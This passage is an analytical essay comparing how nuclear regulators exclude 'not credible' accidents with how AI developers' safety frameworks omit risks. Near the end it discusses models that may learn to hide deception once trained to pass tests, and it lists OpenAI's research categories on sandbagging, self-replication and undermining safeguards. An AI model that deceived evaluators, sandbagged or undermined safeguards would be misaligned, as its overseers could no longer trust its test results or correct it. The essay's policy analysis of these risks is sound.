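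Removing a bounding event may also remove some of the protection against unlisted accidents. In Weaver and colleagues' example of a large reactor, the calculated fuel temperature peaks at 1,870°F in the largest break and 1,167°F in a small one, against a legal limit of 2,200°F. If the largest break were excluded, the owner could run the reactor at higher power. Weaver and colleagues value a 5% power increase at about $212 million per plant over 20 years. The emergency pumps would stay, but they would have more heat to remove, leaving less margin for an unlisted accident.

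The NRC has been moving toward excluding scenarios by stated criteria for years. Its *Draft Rule Conceptual Basis and Draft Rule Language for Proposed Rulemaking* proposed easing the cooling requirements because studies had found the largest break very unlikely. *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2025) would let NRC staff treat breaks at certain locations as beyond the design basis.

### When protection does harm

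If a high-pressure pipe breaks completely, its loose end can whip about and the escaping jet can wreck nearby equipment. Engineers call these the dynamic effects of a break. For more than 15 years, American regulators required plant owners to guard against them with steel pipe restraints and jet shields.

Workers often had to remove a pipe's restraints before inspecting it, which kept them near radioactive equipment for longer. If they put a restraint back slightly out of line, the pipe could bind as it heated and expanded, and the added stress made a break more likely. Plants were also adding snubbers, devices that hold a pipe still during an earthquake, and these made the piping more rigid. An NRC inspector told Nichols and Wildavsky that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers".

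In 1986 the NRC let owners of pressurised-water reactors, which keep their cooling water from boiling, disregard dynamic effects in the main cooling loops. The next year its staff proposed extending this to all high-pressure piping that met strict criteria. Conran (1987), in *Summary and Issue Identification for CRGR Agenda Item*, briefed the NRC's internal review committee on the proposal. The staff paper attached to his memo stated that the devices "reduce safety and increase worker radiation exposures", and estimated what owners would gain by removing them:

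| Reactors | Worker dose avoided, in person-rem (range) | Savings (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 pressurised-water reactors | 34,000 (8,600 to 110,000) | $186 million ($87 million to $277 million) |
| 38 boiling-water reactors | 8,600 (5,900 to 10,000) | $30 million ($15 million to $65 million) |

One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person. The staff judged that any added risk to the public was insignificant but did not put a number on it. A rough calculation supports them, if breaks are as rare as they believed. Radiation regulators commonly assume about one fatal cancer per 2,000 person-rem, so 34,000 person-rem would mean about 17 deaths. If the 85 reactors run for another 30 years, or 2,550 reactor-years, and there is one break per million reactor-years, the chance of any break is about one in 400. The restraints would have to save more than 6,000 lives in that one accident to make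 up for the deaths they cause.

At a rate of 1.5 breaks per 10,000 reactor-years, the restraints would be worth keeping if they saved about 45 lives per break. The argument that the restraints do harm therefore depends on the same low estimate of break frequency that people use to argue that they are unnecessary.

The exclusion was also narrow. Owners could remove the restraints, but the plant still needed enough emergency cooling for a complete break of the same pipe. German regulators dropped the complete break from their calculations of these forces in 1981 and told designers to assume an opening of up to 10% of the pipe's cross-section instead.

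Nichols and Wildavsky give other examples of harmful safety measures. NRC staff decided against requiring one plant to start its emergency diesel generators for extra checks, because running them without a load could make them less reliable. Filling a containment building with nitrogen prevents hydrogen from burning after an accident, but inspectors then need breathing apparatus to enter. The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 had disabled several safety systems to run a test meant to improve the plant's protection against a station blackout.

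### Criteria that others can dispute

The pipe rule also shows that outsiders can challenge a regulator's test once it is published. The NRC received 28 letters about the proposal, sorted the comments into 21 issues and changed its position on four. For example, the draft set a single temperature limit of 750°F for evaluating whether steel would slowly deform. After objections, the staff replaced it with 700°F for one family of steels and 800°F for another. Conran noted that the staff had explained "extremely low" probability as about one in a million per reactor-year, and asked why the manual for reviewers did not include that figure.

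Before the rule, the NRC granted exemptions one reactor at a time. Its staff warned that repeated exemptions amounted to changing a basic rule without following the procedures for doing so. Weaver and colleagues make the same argument for a formal rule on the largest pipe break.

The thresholds in the NRC's July 2026 proposal can be scrutinized in the same way. Initial faults expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would belong in the design basis. Those expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years would be beyond it, and rarer ones would generally not be credible. To allow for uncertainty, applicants would use the upper end of each estimate's range.

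In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the approach viable but warned that applicants could confuse the new thresholds with the different ones in NEI 18-04. It suggested adding limits on consequences. It also questioned the draft's claim that a design meeting existing rules automatically has adequate defence in depth, since those rules grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors.

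A published number also lets others check the case for dropping the largest pipe break. No breaks in 20,000 reactor-years shows, with 95% confidence, only that the frequency is below about 1.5 in 10,000 reactor-years (3 ÷ 20,000). That is slightly above the NRC's proposed threshold, so on the operating record alone the break would stay in the design basis. Weaver and colleagues also rely on calculations of how cracks grow, which put the frequency of breaks from cracks alone at around one in a trillion reactor-years. They put breaks caused by earthquakes at between one in 10 million and one in a million. Earthquakes therefore account for nearly all of the estimated risk, and the crack estimate matters much less than how well engineers understand a particular site.

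In the 1950s the AEC judged the rupture of a reactor vessel incredible without giving a figure, so nobody could check the judgment. OpenAI, by contrast, has published its definition of severe harm, which lets critics argue that persuasion can meet it. A company that had never mentioned persuasion would have given them less to argue with.

### What writers on AI take from nuclear practice

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy and regulation. Hatz found that writers on domestic safety regulation were "quite optimistic" that AI rules could build on proven frameworks. Writers who considered an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency were more doubtful, because software is harder to track than uranium and changes faster than institutions can respond.

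The optimists mostly want developers to set risk categories and acceptable levels of risk in advance. One proposal would require a developer to show that certain risks stay below those levels, and several call for a single outside regulator with powers to audit or to respond to incidents. They would adopt the nuclear threshold along with the burden of proof and outside inspection, so a developer that adopted only the threshold could not claim their support.

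Hatz counted only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations, so writers who saw nothing worth borrowing were less likely to be included. The optimism also concerns proposals that few governments have tried.

### What the argument needs

The pipe rule depended on well-understood physics, as engineers had tested how the steel in these pipes cracks. The steel is ductile, meaning it stretches before it tears, so a crack normally grows through the wall and leaks long before the pipe can break. Operators can detect the leak and shut the reactor down. This principle, known as leak-before-break, may fail if corrosion weakens the pipe over a wide area or a sudden surge of water strikes it.

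In 1986 a pipe burst at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia and killed four workers. Erosion and corrosion had thinned its half-inch wall to as little as a twentieth of an inch. It was an ordinary carbon-steel pipe outside the reactor's main cooling system, and inspections could have found the thinning. An exclusion of this kind is therefore justified only while the pipes continue to be inspected. Conran suggested that the committee ask how the staff had taken Surry into account.

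Safety margins have to remain after scenarios are excluded. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant withstood an earthquake its designers had not expected because they had built in more strength than their estimate required. An owner who uses a low estimate to justify removing that extra strength is no longer protected if the estimate is wrong.

An independent reviewer also has to check the analysis. American rules allow owners to exclude dynamic effects only when the NRC has reviewed and approved the analysis. In *ACRS Comments on Proposed Final Broad Scope Rule* (1987), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards endorsed the criteria as conservative enough, but two members, David Okrent and Glenn Reed, objected to applying them to boiling-water reactors, whose pipes had a long history of corrosion cracking. According to Weaver and colleagues, the NRC still had not approved leak-before-break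 for those reactors' main piping by early 2026.

AI developers, by contrast, approve their own exclusions. Whether anyone understands AI harms well enough to estimate how unlikely they are is a separate question.

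## The case against excluding scenarios as not credible

American regulators could exclude the dynamic effects of a pipe break from the design basis because engineers had tested the steel and inspectors could look for cracks. Critics of exclusion think such cases are rare, and that engineers usually call an accident "not credible" when nobody has seen it happen, nobody can test for it and protection would be expensive.

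### Farmer's objection

In 1967, F. R. Farmer objected that the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary. *Reactor Safety*, a set of MIT lecture notes, summarises his view as being that separating credible from incredible accidents "is not logical". One fault can have many outcomes. After a pipe breaks, the reactor may cool down safely, the emergency cooling may start late, or part of it may fail and let radioactive material escape. A regulator who divides these outcomes into credible and incredible ones ignores the incredible ones. According to Wellock, Farmer wanted to analyse "a spectrum of events", each with its own probability and consequences.

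Concentrating on the worst credible accident can also set the wrong standard for safety equipment. Suppose a plant must limit the chance of a meltdown to one in a million per year, and that either a large pipe break or a minor disturbance would cause one if the shutdown system failed. If the pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, the system can fail one time in 100 and still meet the target. If the disturbance happens every year, the system can fail only one time in a million. In a comment on the NRC blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a reader recalled making a similar point in a 1968 paper, which editors at the UK Atomic Energy Authority delayed because it criticised the American approach.

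John Ablitt of the same authority had complained in 1965 that people differed widely in what they found credible, and that commercial pressure could sway the judgement. In the doctoral thesis *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events*, Critchley (1984) replied that engineers use "credible" for opinions that competent designers and safety assessors reach after debate, not for personal beliefs. Debate is a stronger safeguard when the participants have different interests than when they share a stake in the answer, as the four American reactor vendors did when they all judged a failed shutdown not credible.

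Farmer wanted to replace the list of credible accidents with numerical risk estimates. Many later critics distrust those estimates as well as the list, so their arguments also apply to a cut-off based on a careful risk assessment.

### No list is provably complete

In *Design Basis Accidents* (2009), a text for nuclear engineering students, Snell and a colleague state that no method of identifying accidents in advance can guarantee a complete list. They cite the *Titanic*, the *Hindenburg* and the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England as accidents that came as surprises. In *Empires built on sand* (2020), Downer and Ramana draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain that reactors are especially prone to surprises because their parts depend closely on one another and interact in complicated ways. A list of individual failures can therefore miss what happens when several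 combine.

Analysts may also overlook problems within the scenarios they do list. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared the assumptions in plant owners' risk assessments with what happened at their plants. The assessments assumed that plants met every safety requirement and that designs had no faults, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year and hundreds of design faults. They also assumed that reactor vessels could not fail, although brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. They considered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the pools of used fuel.

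The best reply is that a list can be useful without being complete, and that engineers can improve it by searching in more than one way. Snell and his colleague illustrate this with a car. Working from the top down, an engineer starts with the driver's death and asks what could cause it, such as a collision, a fire or carbon monoxide. Working from the bottom up, the engineer takes each component, such as a brake line, and asks what happens if it fails. Snell and his colleague think a knowledgeable analyst who uses both methods can find most of the possible accidents.

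The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 supports this reply. According to Wellock, it identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident four years later. Lochbaum quotes the NRC official Robert Bernero, who said in 1983 that risk analysis "had anticipated a TMI-type event", but that the industry had concentrated on using it to show that plants met safety goals. Bernero's complaint helps both sides, because the analysis found the danger, but people who mainly wanted to know whether the total risk was low enough did not act on it.

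Canadian regulators partly avoided this problem. After a 1952 accident at the NRX research reactor, to which the shutdown system's complicated design contributed, they required designers to analyse every accident assuming that one shutdown system had failed completely, however unlikely that was. The designers of Canada's power reactors eventually added a second, fully independent system. It protects the plant whatever made the first one fail, so designers don't have to list the possible causes of that failure.

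### One in a million cannot be confirmed

Regulators who exclude an accident because they estimate its probability at one in a million per year can't use operating experience to check that estimate. As with the AEC staff's goal, they would need about three million reactor-years without an accident, which would take the world's roughly 440 power reactors about 6,800 years.

Engineers normally learn how reliable a machine is by counting its failures in use. Downer and Ramana point out that for reactors they have to infer it instead, from tests of individual parts and models of how those parts work together. A claim of extreme reliability is therefore also a claim that the models are almost perfect. Westinghouse estimated that its AP1000 reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 2.4 million years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the models behind that figure are badly wrong and that the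 true rate is one in 10,000 years. The overall estimate then becomes:

0.99 × (4.2 × 10⁻⁷) + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

That is about one in 700,000 years, more than three times the original estimate. Most of it comes from the 1% doubt, so lowering the original estimate would hardly change the total.

Downer and Ramana describe how much judgement went into the AP1000's approval. Westinghouse planned to build 60% of the walls of the reactor's outer shield from a lighter type of steel-and-concrete module. The module failed a strength test agreed with the NRC, and Westinghouse lacked the facilities to complete another test. The NRC decided that the failed test did not suit a first-of-a-kind design and accepted computer simulations in place of the uncompleted one. John Ma, an NRC structural engineer, formally objected that a new design called for more caution and that the software was meant for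 simpler structures. The NRC answered that it had no specific evidence that the simulations were wrong, and approved the design. Ma's objection does not prove that the building is weak, but a figure of one in 2.4 million years does not convey this disagreement.

Nobody can check these estimates against a record of accidents, but Lochbaum compared them with one another. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas share a standard design, yet in their owners' studies some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Watts Bar in Tennessee first appeared 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, a plant with the same design and owner, but only twice as likely after recalculation. Differences that large could put an event below a cut-off at one plant and above it at another of the same design.

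Estimates of how often a reactor vessel ruptures range from less than one in a million per year to one in 100 million per year. Snell and his colleague advise scepticism about such numbers and prefer to call the frequency "low enough". Snell once reviewed a Russian heating reactor whose designers had put the vessel inside a second one in case it ruptured. Doing this for a large power reactor would be prohibitively expensive. Cost as well as probability therefore helps determine whether designers treat vessel rupture as an accident the reactor must withstand.

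Canada's early regulators answered the verification problem by setting only targets that a plant could be shown to meet. In 1961 G. C. Laurence, who later headed the country's nuclear regulator, wanted disasters to be rarer than one in 100,000 years. He divided this into three targets: a serious process failure no more than once in ten years, a failure of the protective systems no more than once in 100 demands, and a failure of the containment no more than once in 100 demands. A few years of experience could test each one. For example, 300 successful tests in a row show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 demands, and weekly testing would reach that number in about six years.

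Multiplying the three figures is valid only if the systems fail independently. If a single cause disables the protective system and the containment together once in 1,000 demands, disasters would be ten times as frequent as Laurence's goal allows. Ruling out a shared cause frequent enough to reach that limit by itself would take about 30,000 joint tests, or nearly 600 years of weekly testing. His method makes most of the calculation testable, but not the assumption of independence, which is the part engineers most often get wrong.

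Defenders of risk assessment can also argue that its main use is to compare designs, not to measure absolute safety. Downer and Ramana report that the NRC's leading specialists say this in private. This defends the method well, since an error common to two designs matters less when engineers only want to know which is safer. But it doesn't justify using a cut-off to exclude scenarios, because that requires an absolute figure.

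### Small frequencies add up

A cut-off limits each scenario separately. Suppose regulators exclude 100 scenarios at each of the world's 440 reactors, and each scenario has a frequency of one in a million per year. The number of excluded accidents to expect in ten years is:

100 × 10⁻⁶ × 440 × 10 = 0.44

If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 36%. A stricter cut-off helps only if the list does not grow to match:

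| Scenarios excluded per reactor | Frequency of each, per year | Expected accidents in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a million | 0.044 | 4% |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.44 | 36% |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.044 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.44 | 36% |

This objection is the easiest to answer. Limiting each scenario to a tenth of the overall goal, as the AEC's staff did, works if only a few scenarios come close to the limit, and many excluded scenarios are probably far below it. If the average were a tenth of the cut-off, the expected number in the example would fall from 0.44 to 0.044. Some excluded events would also not release radioactivity, because other defences would hold.

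Regulators could go further and limit the combined estimated frequency of all the scenarios an applicant excludes. That would remove the incentive to divide one accident scenario into many less frequent ones. The total would still include only the scenarios the applicant had listed, and it would be no more reliable than the individual estimates.

### Exclusion can stop the research

Calling an accident not credible gives people less reason to study it, and a lack of evidence against that judgement means little if nobody is looking for it. After the AEC shifted research money from molten cores to cooling tests, it was less likely to find out that its judgement about meltdowns was mistaken.

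Downer and Ramana see the same pattern in research on the consequences of large accidents, which they say lacks money because officials consider it unnecessary. They note that American emergency plans include evacuation zones, stocks of medicine and fallout models for small leaks, but not for more serious accidents. Officials also have reasons not to dwell on their doubts. A 2004 NRC guide advised staff to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee" when talking to the public about reactors. A nuclear regulator could be wrong by a factor of 100 for decades without anyone noticing, whereas food regulators learn of their mistakes when people fall ill.

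The best reply is that, in the same episode, exclusion did not stop all the research that could correct it. The AEC's cooling tests examined the assumption behind the exclusion, and those in Idaho produced evidence against it. The agency also commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated that meltdowns were far from incredible. But the study came only after pressure from a senator, a court and another federal agency, and operators could not learn from cooling tests what to do once a core had melted.

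A regulator could reduce the danger by funding research into the assumption behind each exclusion. Critchley proposed another source of evidence, the steady run of minor faults and incidents at working plants, which he called "event-noise". He thought severe accidents almost always involve human error, and that inspectors would learn more by watching these small failures than analysts would by refining the probability of an already unlikely event. Such faults occur even if a regulator has excluded the accident they might lead to.

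### What AI frameworks assume about omitted risks

Critics of AI developers use several of the same arguments. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, but wrote for themselves. They argued that a company can guard against every risk on its list and still not know the total risk, and that the frameworks assume, without evidence, that any omitted risk is low enough to ignore.

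Collman and his co-authors use persuasion as their main example. Anthropic had committed to making a "compelling case" that the threat models it was not evaluating posed no substantial risk, but it left persuasion out because nobody understood it well enough. They accept that a company could omit persuasion if it had good evidence that the risk was below some stated percentage, but they do not accept ignorance as a reason, because a poorly understood risk may be large.

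They also suspect that AI capabilities improve together. A model that crosses a threshold on the company's list may also have crossed others that nobody listed, and safeguards against the first may do nothing about the rest. An engineer would call the general improvement in reasoning behind these gains a common cause. They add that several abilities could each help someone make a pathogen, including practical knowledge of biology, long-term planning and skill at learning new tasks. A test of only one could miss the others.

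Testing can make AI failures harder to see. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, compares this with a refinery valve that has stuck open unnoticed. If developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and then train it to pass that test, the model may stop deceiving them or may get better at hiding it, and they can no longer use the test to find out which. A developer that excluded deception as not credible because the score had improved would be relying on evidence that its own training had made unreliable.

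Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that tests miss a dangerous capability and the risk they are willing to accept. They would accept a guess if the company revised it as it learned more. They praise mature industries for quantifying the risk of catastrophe, whereas the nuclear critics Downer and Ramana think those numbers have given regulators a false authority.

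The two positions are compatible if the published estimate includes its uncertainty. A company that put the yearly chance of a disaster between one in a million and one in ten would be admitting how little it knew, and could hardly use the lower figure to justify dropping the risk. But companies would be under pressure to publish only the lower figure, and outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong.

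Some of the criticism is now out of date. The review covered OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced that same month, and Google DeepMind added its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. But OpenAI dropped persuasion from the new framework without estimating how likely the harm was, so the objection about omitted risks applies more strongly there. The authors believe that disaster is very likely if anyone builds AI far more capable than people. Readers who disagree can still accept the narrower point that leaving a risk off a list is not evidence that it is small.

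### Safety terms with new meanings

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, object to the way developers use safety engineering terms. They are concerned mainly with military uses of AI. They fear that officials will approve a system because its developer uses familiar terms, without noticing that the terms no longer refer to the same checks.

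In engineering, the standard for "safe enough" exists before anyone writes a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case to help set the target for its safeguards, because a developer that does this can choose a standard its system already meets. They also object to how AI developers use the term "red-teaming". In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects and responds to it, while AI developers use it for prompting a model to produce harmful output. Such prompting can reveal faults, but it does not test how the model will behave as part of a weapons system.

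Khlaaf and Myers West want society to set the level of acceptable risk first. They cite Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave the decision to others. Starr, who complained of "nuclear hypochondriacs", wanted a numerical standard because he expected nuclear power to meet it, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West want one because they doubt that AI systems can.

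They write that democratic deliberation largely established American nuclear safety thresholds, which is somewhat generous. The AEC's staff wrote their first numerical goal informally, and the agency excluded Class 9 accidents on its own judgement. Outside challenges came later. The contrast between nuclear safety and AI is therefore smaller than they suggest, although the AEC, unlike an AI company, was a public body that a court could order to reconsider.

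Khlaaf and Myers West themselves dismiss some scenarios. They call existential risks from AI "speculative" and consider claims about models acting on their own intentions too hypothetical to support a safety assessment. The MIRI engineer calls human extinction the worst credible scenario. If no one may exclude a risk as not credible, Khlaaf and Myers West would have to assess extinction too.

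## The case for lighter duties in place of exclusion

A regulator who leaves an accident out of the design basis can still require the plant's owner, for example, to install an extra pump or to show by a realistic calculation that the core would survive for eight hours. Supporters of this approach accept that no plant can withstand everything, but they don't think a low estimated frequency should end the owner's responsibilities.

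American regulators came to this view slowly. Nourbakhsh, an adviser to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, explains in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission historically imposed only a few direct requirements for severe accidents, such as emergency planning. It concentrated on making such accidents unlikely, and assumed defence in depth had made them so improbable that owners did not need to plan to limit the damage.

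### Failed shutdowns and blackouts

The 1984 rule on failed shutdowns came a year after shutdown breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey twice failed to open automatically, leaving operators to stop the reactor by hand. The NRC kept such failures outside the design basis but required equipment to deal with them. Boiling-water reactors had to have a second way to trigger the control rods, an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core (less flow means less power), and a system able to inject enough neutron-absorbing boron. Pressurised-water reactors had to have a separate circuit to start the backup water supply and stop the turbine, and some also had to have a second shutdown system.

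The new equipment had to be independent of the normal shutdown system, but it did not have to meet the full quality standards for safety equipment. This made it cheaper, and it let the NRC act without settling its argument with General Electric over the frequency of failed shutdowns. The agency only had to find that a failed shutdown was likely enough to justify the cost of some extra circuits and pumps.

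The station blackout rule followed in 1988. Each plant had to show that it could keep its core cool without alternating current for a set period, which NRC guidance put at between two and 16 hours. Most plants had to cover four or eight hours. The period depended on how many emergency generators a plant had, how reliable they were, how often the grid failed there and how long power usually took to return. An owner with better generators could qualify for a shorter period, but could not avoid the duty by arguing that its generators would never fail.

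The rule is lighter than a design-basis requirement because the analysis assumes no other problems, such as a further single failure or a simultaneous pipe break. Batteries run the instruments while steam from the reactor drives the pumps that supply cooling water. Owners could also install an additional power source.

In the hypothetical plant with two generators, blackouts occur about once in 9,000 years, mostly from the shared cause. Suppose half of them last longer than four hours and a tenth last longer than eight. A plant that can cope for four hours then faces a longer blackout once in 18,000 years, and one that can cope for eight hours faces it once in 91,000 years. With the same generators, the extra four hours make a blackout that outlasts the plant's coping time about five times less frequent.

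### When the core has already melted

Neither rule covers what operators should do after the fuel starts to melt. In 1988 the NRC asked every owner to search its plant for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and during the 1990s the industry wrote severe-accident management guidelines. These help staff choose among bad options, for example when deciding whether to pour water onto a molten core if the steam might overpressurise the containment. Owners had voluntarily adopted the guidelines by the end of 1998.

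In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, NRC inspectors found that some plants had not kept the guidelines up to date or practised using them. The NRC's staff then proposed making them compulsory. The Commission, the agency's governing body, rejected the proposal in 2015, and plant owners instead promised in writing to maintain the guidelines.

Cost played a large part in that decision. As Nourbakhsh explains, the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires. Further safety improvements are discretionary, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 1987 that the agency may weigh their costs against their benefits. A duty in the middle tier can fall into either category, and the category determines whether the NRC may consider cost. The task force that reviewed American rules after Fukushima called mitigation beyond the design basis "an essential element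 of adequate protection" (quoted in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’*). The NRC treated portable pumps as necessary for adequate protection, but not the severe-accident guidelines.

### Design extension conditions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) formally included the middle tier in its 2012 requirements for new plants, under the name "design extension conditions". These are accidents that are more severe than the design-basis ones, or involve additional failures, and that designers must still consider. Some, such as a station blackout, do not involve a meltdown. For those that do, the designer must show that the containment would still hold back most of the radioactive material.

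Designers choose these conditions using engineering judgement, conventional safety analysis and probabilistic risk assessment, so a low calculated frequency alone doesn't determine the choice. Any release must be small enough that measures to protect the public, such as evacuation, can be limited in area and duration.

The main relief is in the method of analysis. Design-basis calculations use deliberately pessimistic inputs, while calculations for extension conditions may use best estimates. The traditional American method for pipe breaks, for example, adds 20% to the heat that the fuel keeps producing after shutdown, so a tank of cooling water that would last eight hours on a realistic estimate is calculated to last six hours and 40 minutes. Designers of an extension case may also rely on equipment that does not meet full safety standards, and need not assume that one of their pumps has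 failed.

Best estimates show what would probably happen if the physics is well understood. But few experiments resemble a molten core, so a best estimate for one may simply have less margin for error than a conservative one. The IAEA allows countries to require stricter methods.

British practice is similar. ONR places design-basis analysis at the second and third of five levels of defence in depth. It requires less strict analyses for rarer faults, and relies on those to test the rest of a plant's defences.

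The United States has no general tier of this kind. An NRC task force led by Commissioner George Apostolakis recommended a "design-enhancement category", and Nourbakhsh proposed a test for it, under which accidents expected to release radioactivity more than once in a million years should meet the existing dose limits at the site boundary. In 2014 the Commission declined to create such a category. American plant owners therefore have duties for the events that NRC rules cover, while the IAEA expects designers to look for such events themselves.

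### Practical elimination

Some accidents would overwhelm even the extension tier. If the core melts while the reactor is still at high pressure, the melt can burst out and heat the containment so fast that it fails within minutes, before anyone nearby can leave. The IAEA requires designers to have "practically eliminated" any conditions that could cause a release too early or too large for evacuation and similar measures to protect people in time. French and German safety experts had applied the phrase to a joint reactor design in the 1990s.

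A designer can meet this requirement by showing that the conditions are physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that they are extremely unlikely. Under IAEA guidance, meeting a numerical cut-off is not enough by itself. To address the high-pressure melt, European designers added dedicated valves that let operators release the pressure before the melt breaks through.

In the 1950s, the AEC excluded accidents that experts found incredible, including rupture of the reactor vessel. Under practical elimination, the designer must make the case before excluding an accident. Designers still exclude vessel rupture, but they now have to support that decision with evidence on the steel, the manufacturing, the inspections and the way the vessel ages.

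The second route still depends on an argument that an accident is extremely unlikely, which is hard to confirm. But a regulator can at least ask what was done to make the accident unlikely, which is easier to check than an estimate of its frequency.

### Portable pumps and the 2019 rule

At Fukushima the loss of power lasted for days, longer than any period in the 1988 rule. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plant owners to prepare for a blackout of unlimited length that affected every reactor on a site and also cut off the normal supply of cooling water. The industry responded with FLEX, a set of portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables.

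FLEX works in three phases. The plant first relies on installed batteries and steam-driven pumps, then staff connect the portable equipment, and finally the site brings in more from outside. Each site keeps at least one more set of portable equipment than it has reactors, and two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can send more within about a day.

The order did not require owners to predict what would cause the blackout. A pump on a trailer can supply water whether a flood, a fire or an unknown fault disabled the generators. The pump doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful. In the plant that can cope for eight hours, a portable system that fails one time in three would reduce the frequency of unprotected blackouts from once in 91,000 years to about once in 270,000.

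That result assumes that the pumps survive whatever caused the blackout. Suppose the shared cause is always a flood, and the flood also wrecks the shed where the pumps are stored. FLEX then helps only when the generators fail independently, and the figure barely improves, from once in 91,000 years to once in 97,000.

The Commission faced this question in January 2019, when it made the order a permanent rule. Owners had been recalculating their flood and earthquake hazards since 2012, and some results were worse than the original design basis. The staff's draft rule required FLEX to work against the new hazards. By three votes to two, the Commission removed that provision, along with a requirement for drills. The final rule requires reasonable protection of the equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis. The majority preferred to deal with the new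 hazards plant by plant. Commissioner Jeff Baran dissented, objecting that plants could go on preparing for outdated hazards.

Baran's objection is strongest for sites where the new flood estimate is much higher than the old one. At those sites, a flood beyond the design basis could disable both the generators and the equipment meant to replace them. The plant-by-plant reviews could still catch this problem, but the rule gives owners no general duty to catch it.

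### One loss of power under each set of duties

American requirements for a long loss of power become lighter as the situation gets worse:

| Situation | Status | What the owner must have | What the analysis assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | Design basis | Emergency generators of full safety quality, regular tests, and a time limit on running the reactor with one out of service | The worst single failure, pessimistic inputs |
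| The generators fail too, for a set period | 1988 rule | Batteries, steam-driven pumps or another power source, usually for four or eight hours | Nothing else fails |
| Power and normal cooling water stay lost | 2019 rule | Portable equipment, trained staff and help from off site | No fixed end, but natural hazards only as severe as the design basis |
| The fuel melts | Mostly outside both | Emergency plans, and at some boiling-water reactors a vent that works in a meltdown | Severe-accident guidelines are voluntary |

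A new plant built to the IAEA's requirements would have duties in the last row too, because a core melt is a design extension condition. It would also need an alternate power source in case both the grid and the emergency generators fail.

### Whether AI frameworks have such a tier

OpenAI's Research Categories, which cover capabilities that fall short of its five criteria, are the nearest equivalent. Alongside the promised work on threat models and tests, OpenAI commits to publishing summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, the panel of company leaders that oversees the framework, reviews the findings periodically. Each area also has what the company calls a "potential response":

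| Research Category | Response |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
| Self-replication and survival | Make it a Tracked Category |
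| Undermining safeguards | If the model is High or Critical elsewhere, require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Some of OpenAI's responses to these risks are real duties. For sandbagging, the company would have to assume the worst about a score it could not trust, much as a reactor calculation uses pessimistic inputs. For self-replication, it would only move the risk to its main list, and it does not specify what finding would cause the move.

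Duties on the main list are much heavier. A High rating requires safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Persuasion is on neither list, so OpenAI relies on its product rules and misuse investigations, and says it continues to study how persuasive its models are. These measures may do more good than a threshold would, but no test result obliges the company to add a safeguard or delay a release. In its separate governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But it sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, so outsiders can't tell what level would be unacceptable.

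### A duty that waited for a measurement

The response for long-range autonomy became important in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it rated High for cyberattacks. Under the framework, a High cyber rating required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, which the model had not shown.

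In the model's system card, the safety report published with it, OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, relying instead on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of computer tasks. The card also included some evidence the other way, since a US government testing centre had seen the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

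*ChatGPT Agent*, an online review of an OpenAI product released in July 2025, had already described the trigger as ambiguous and noted that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy.

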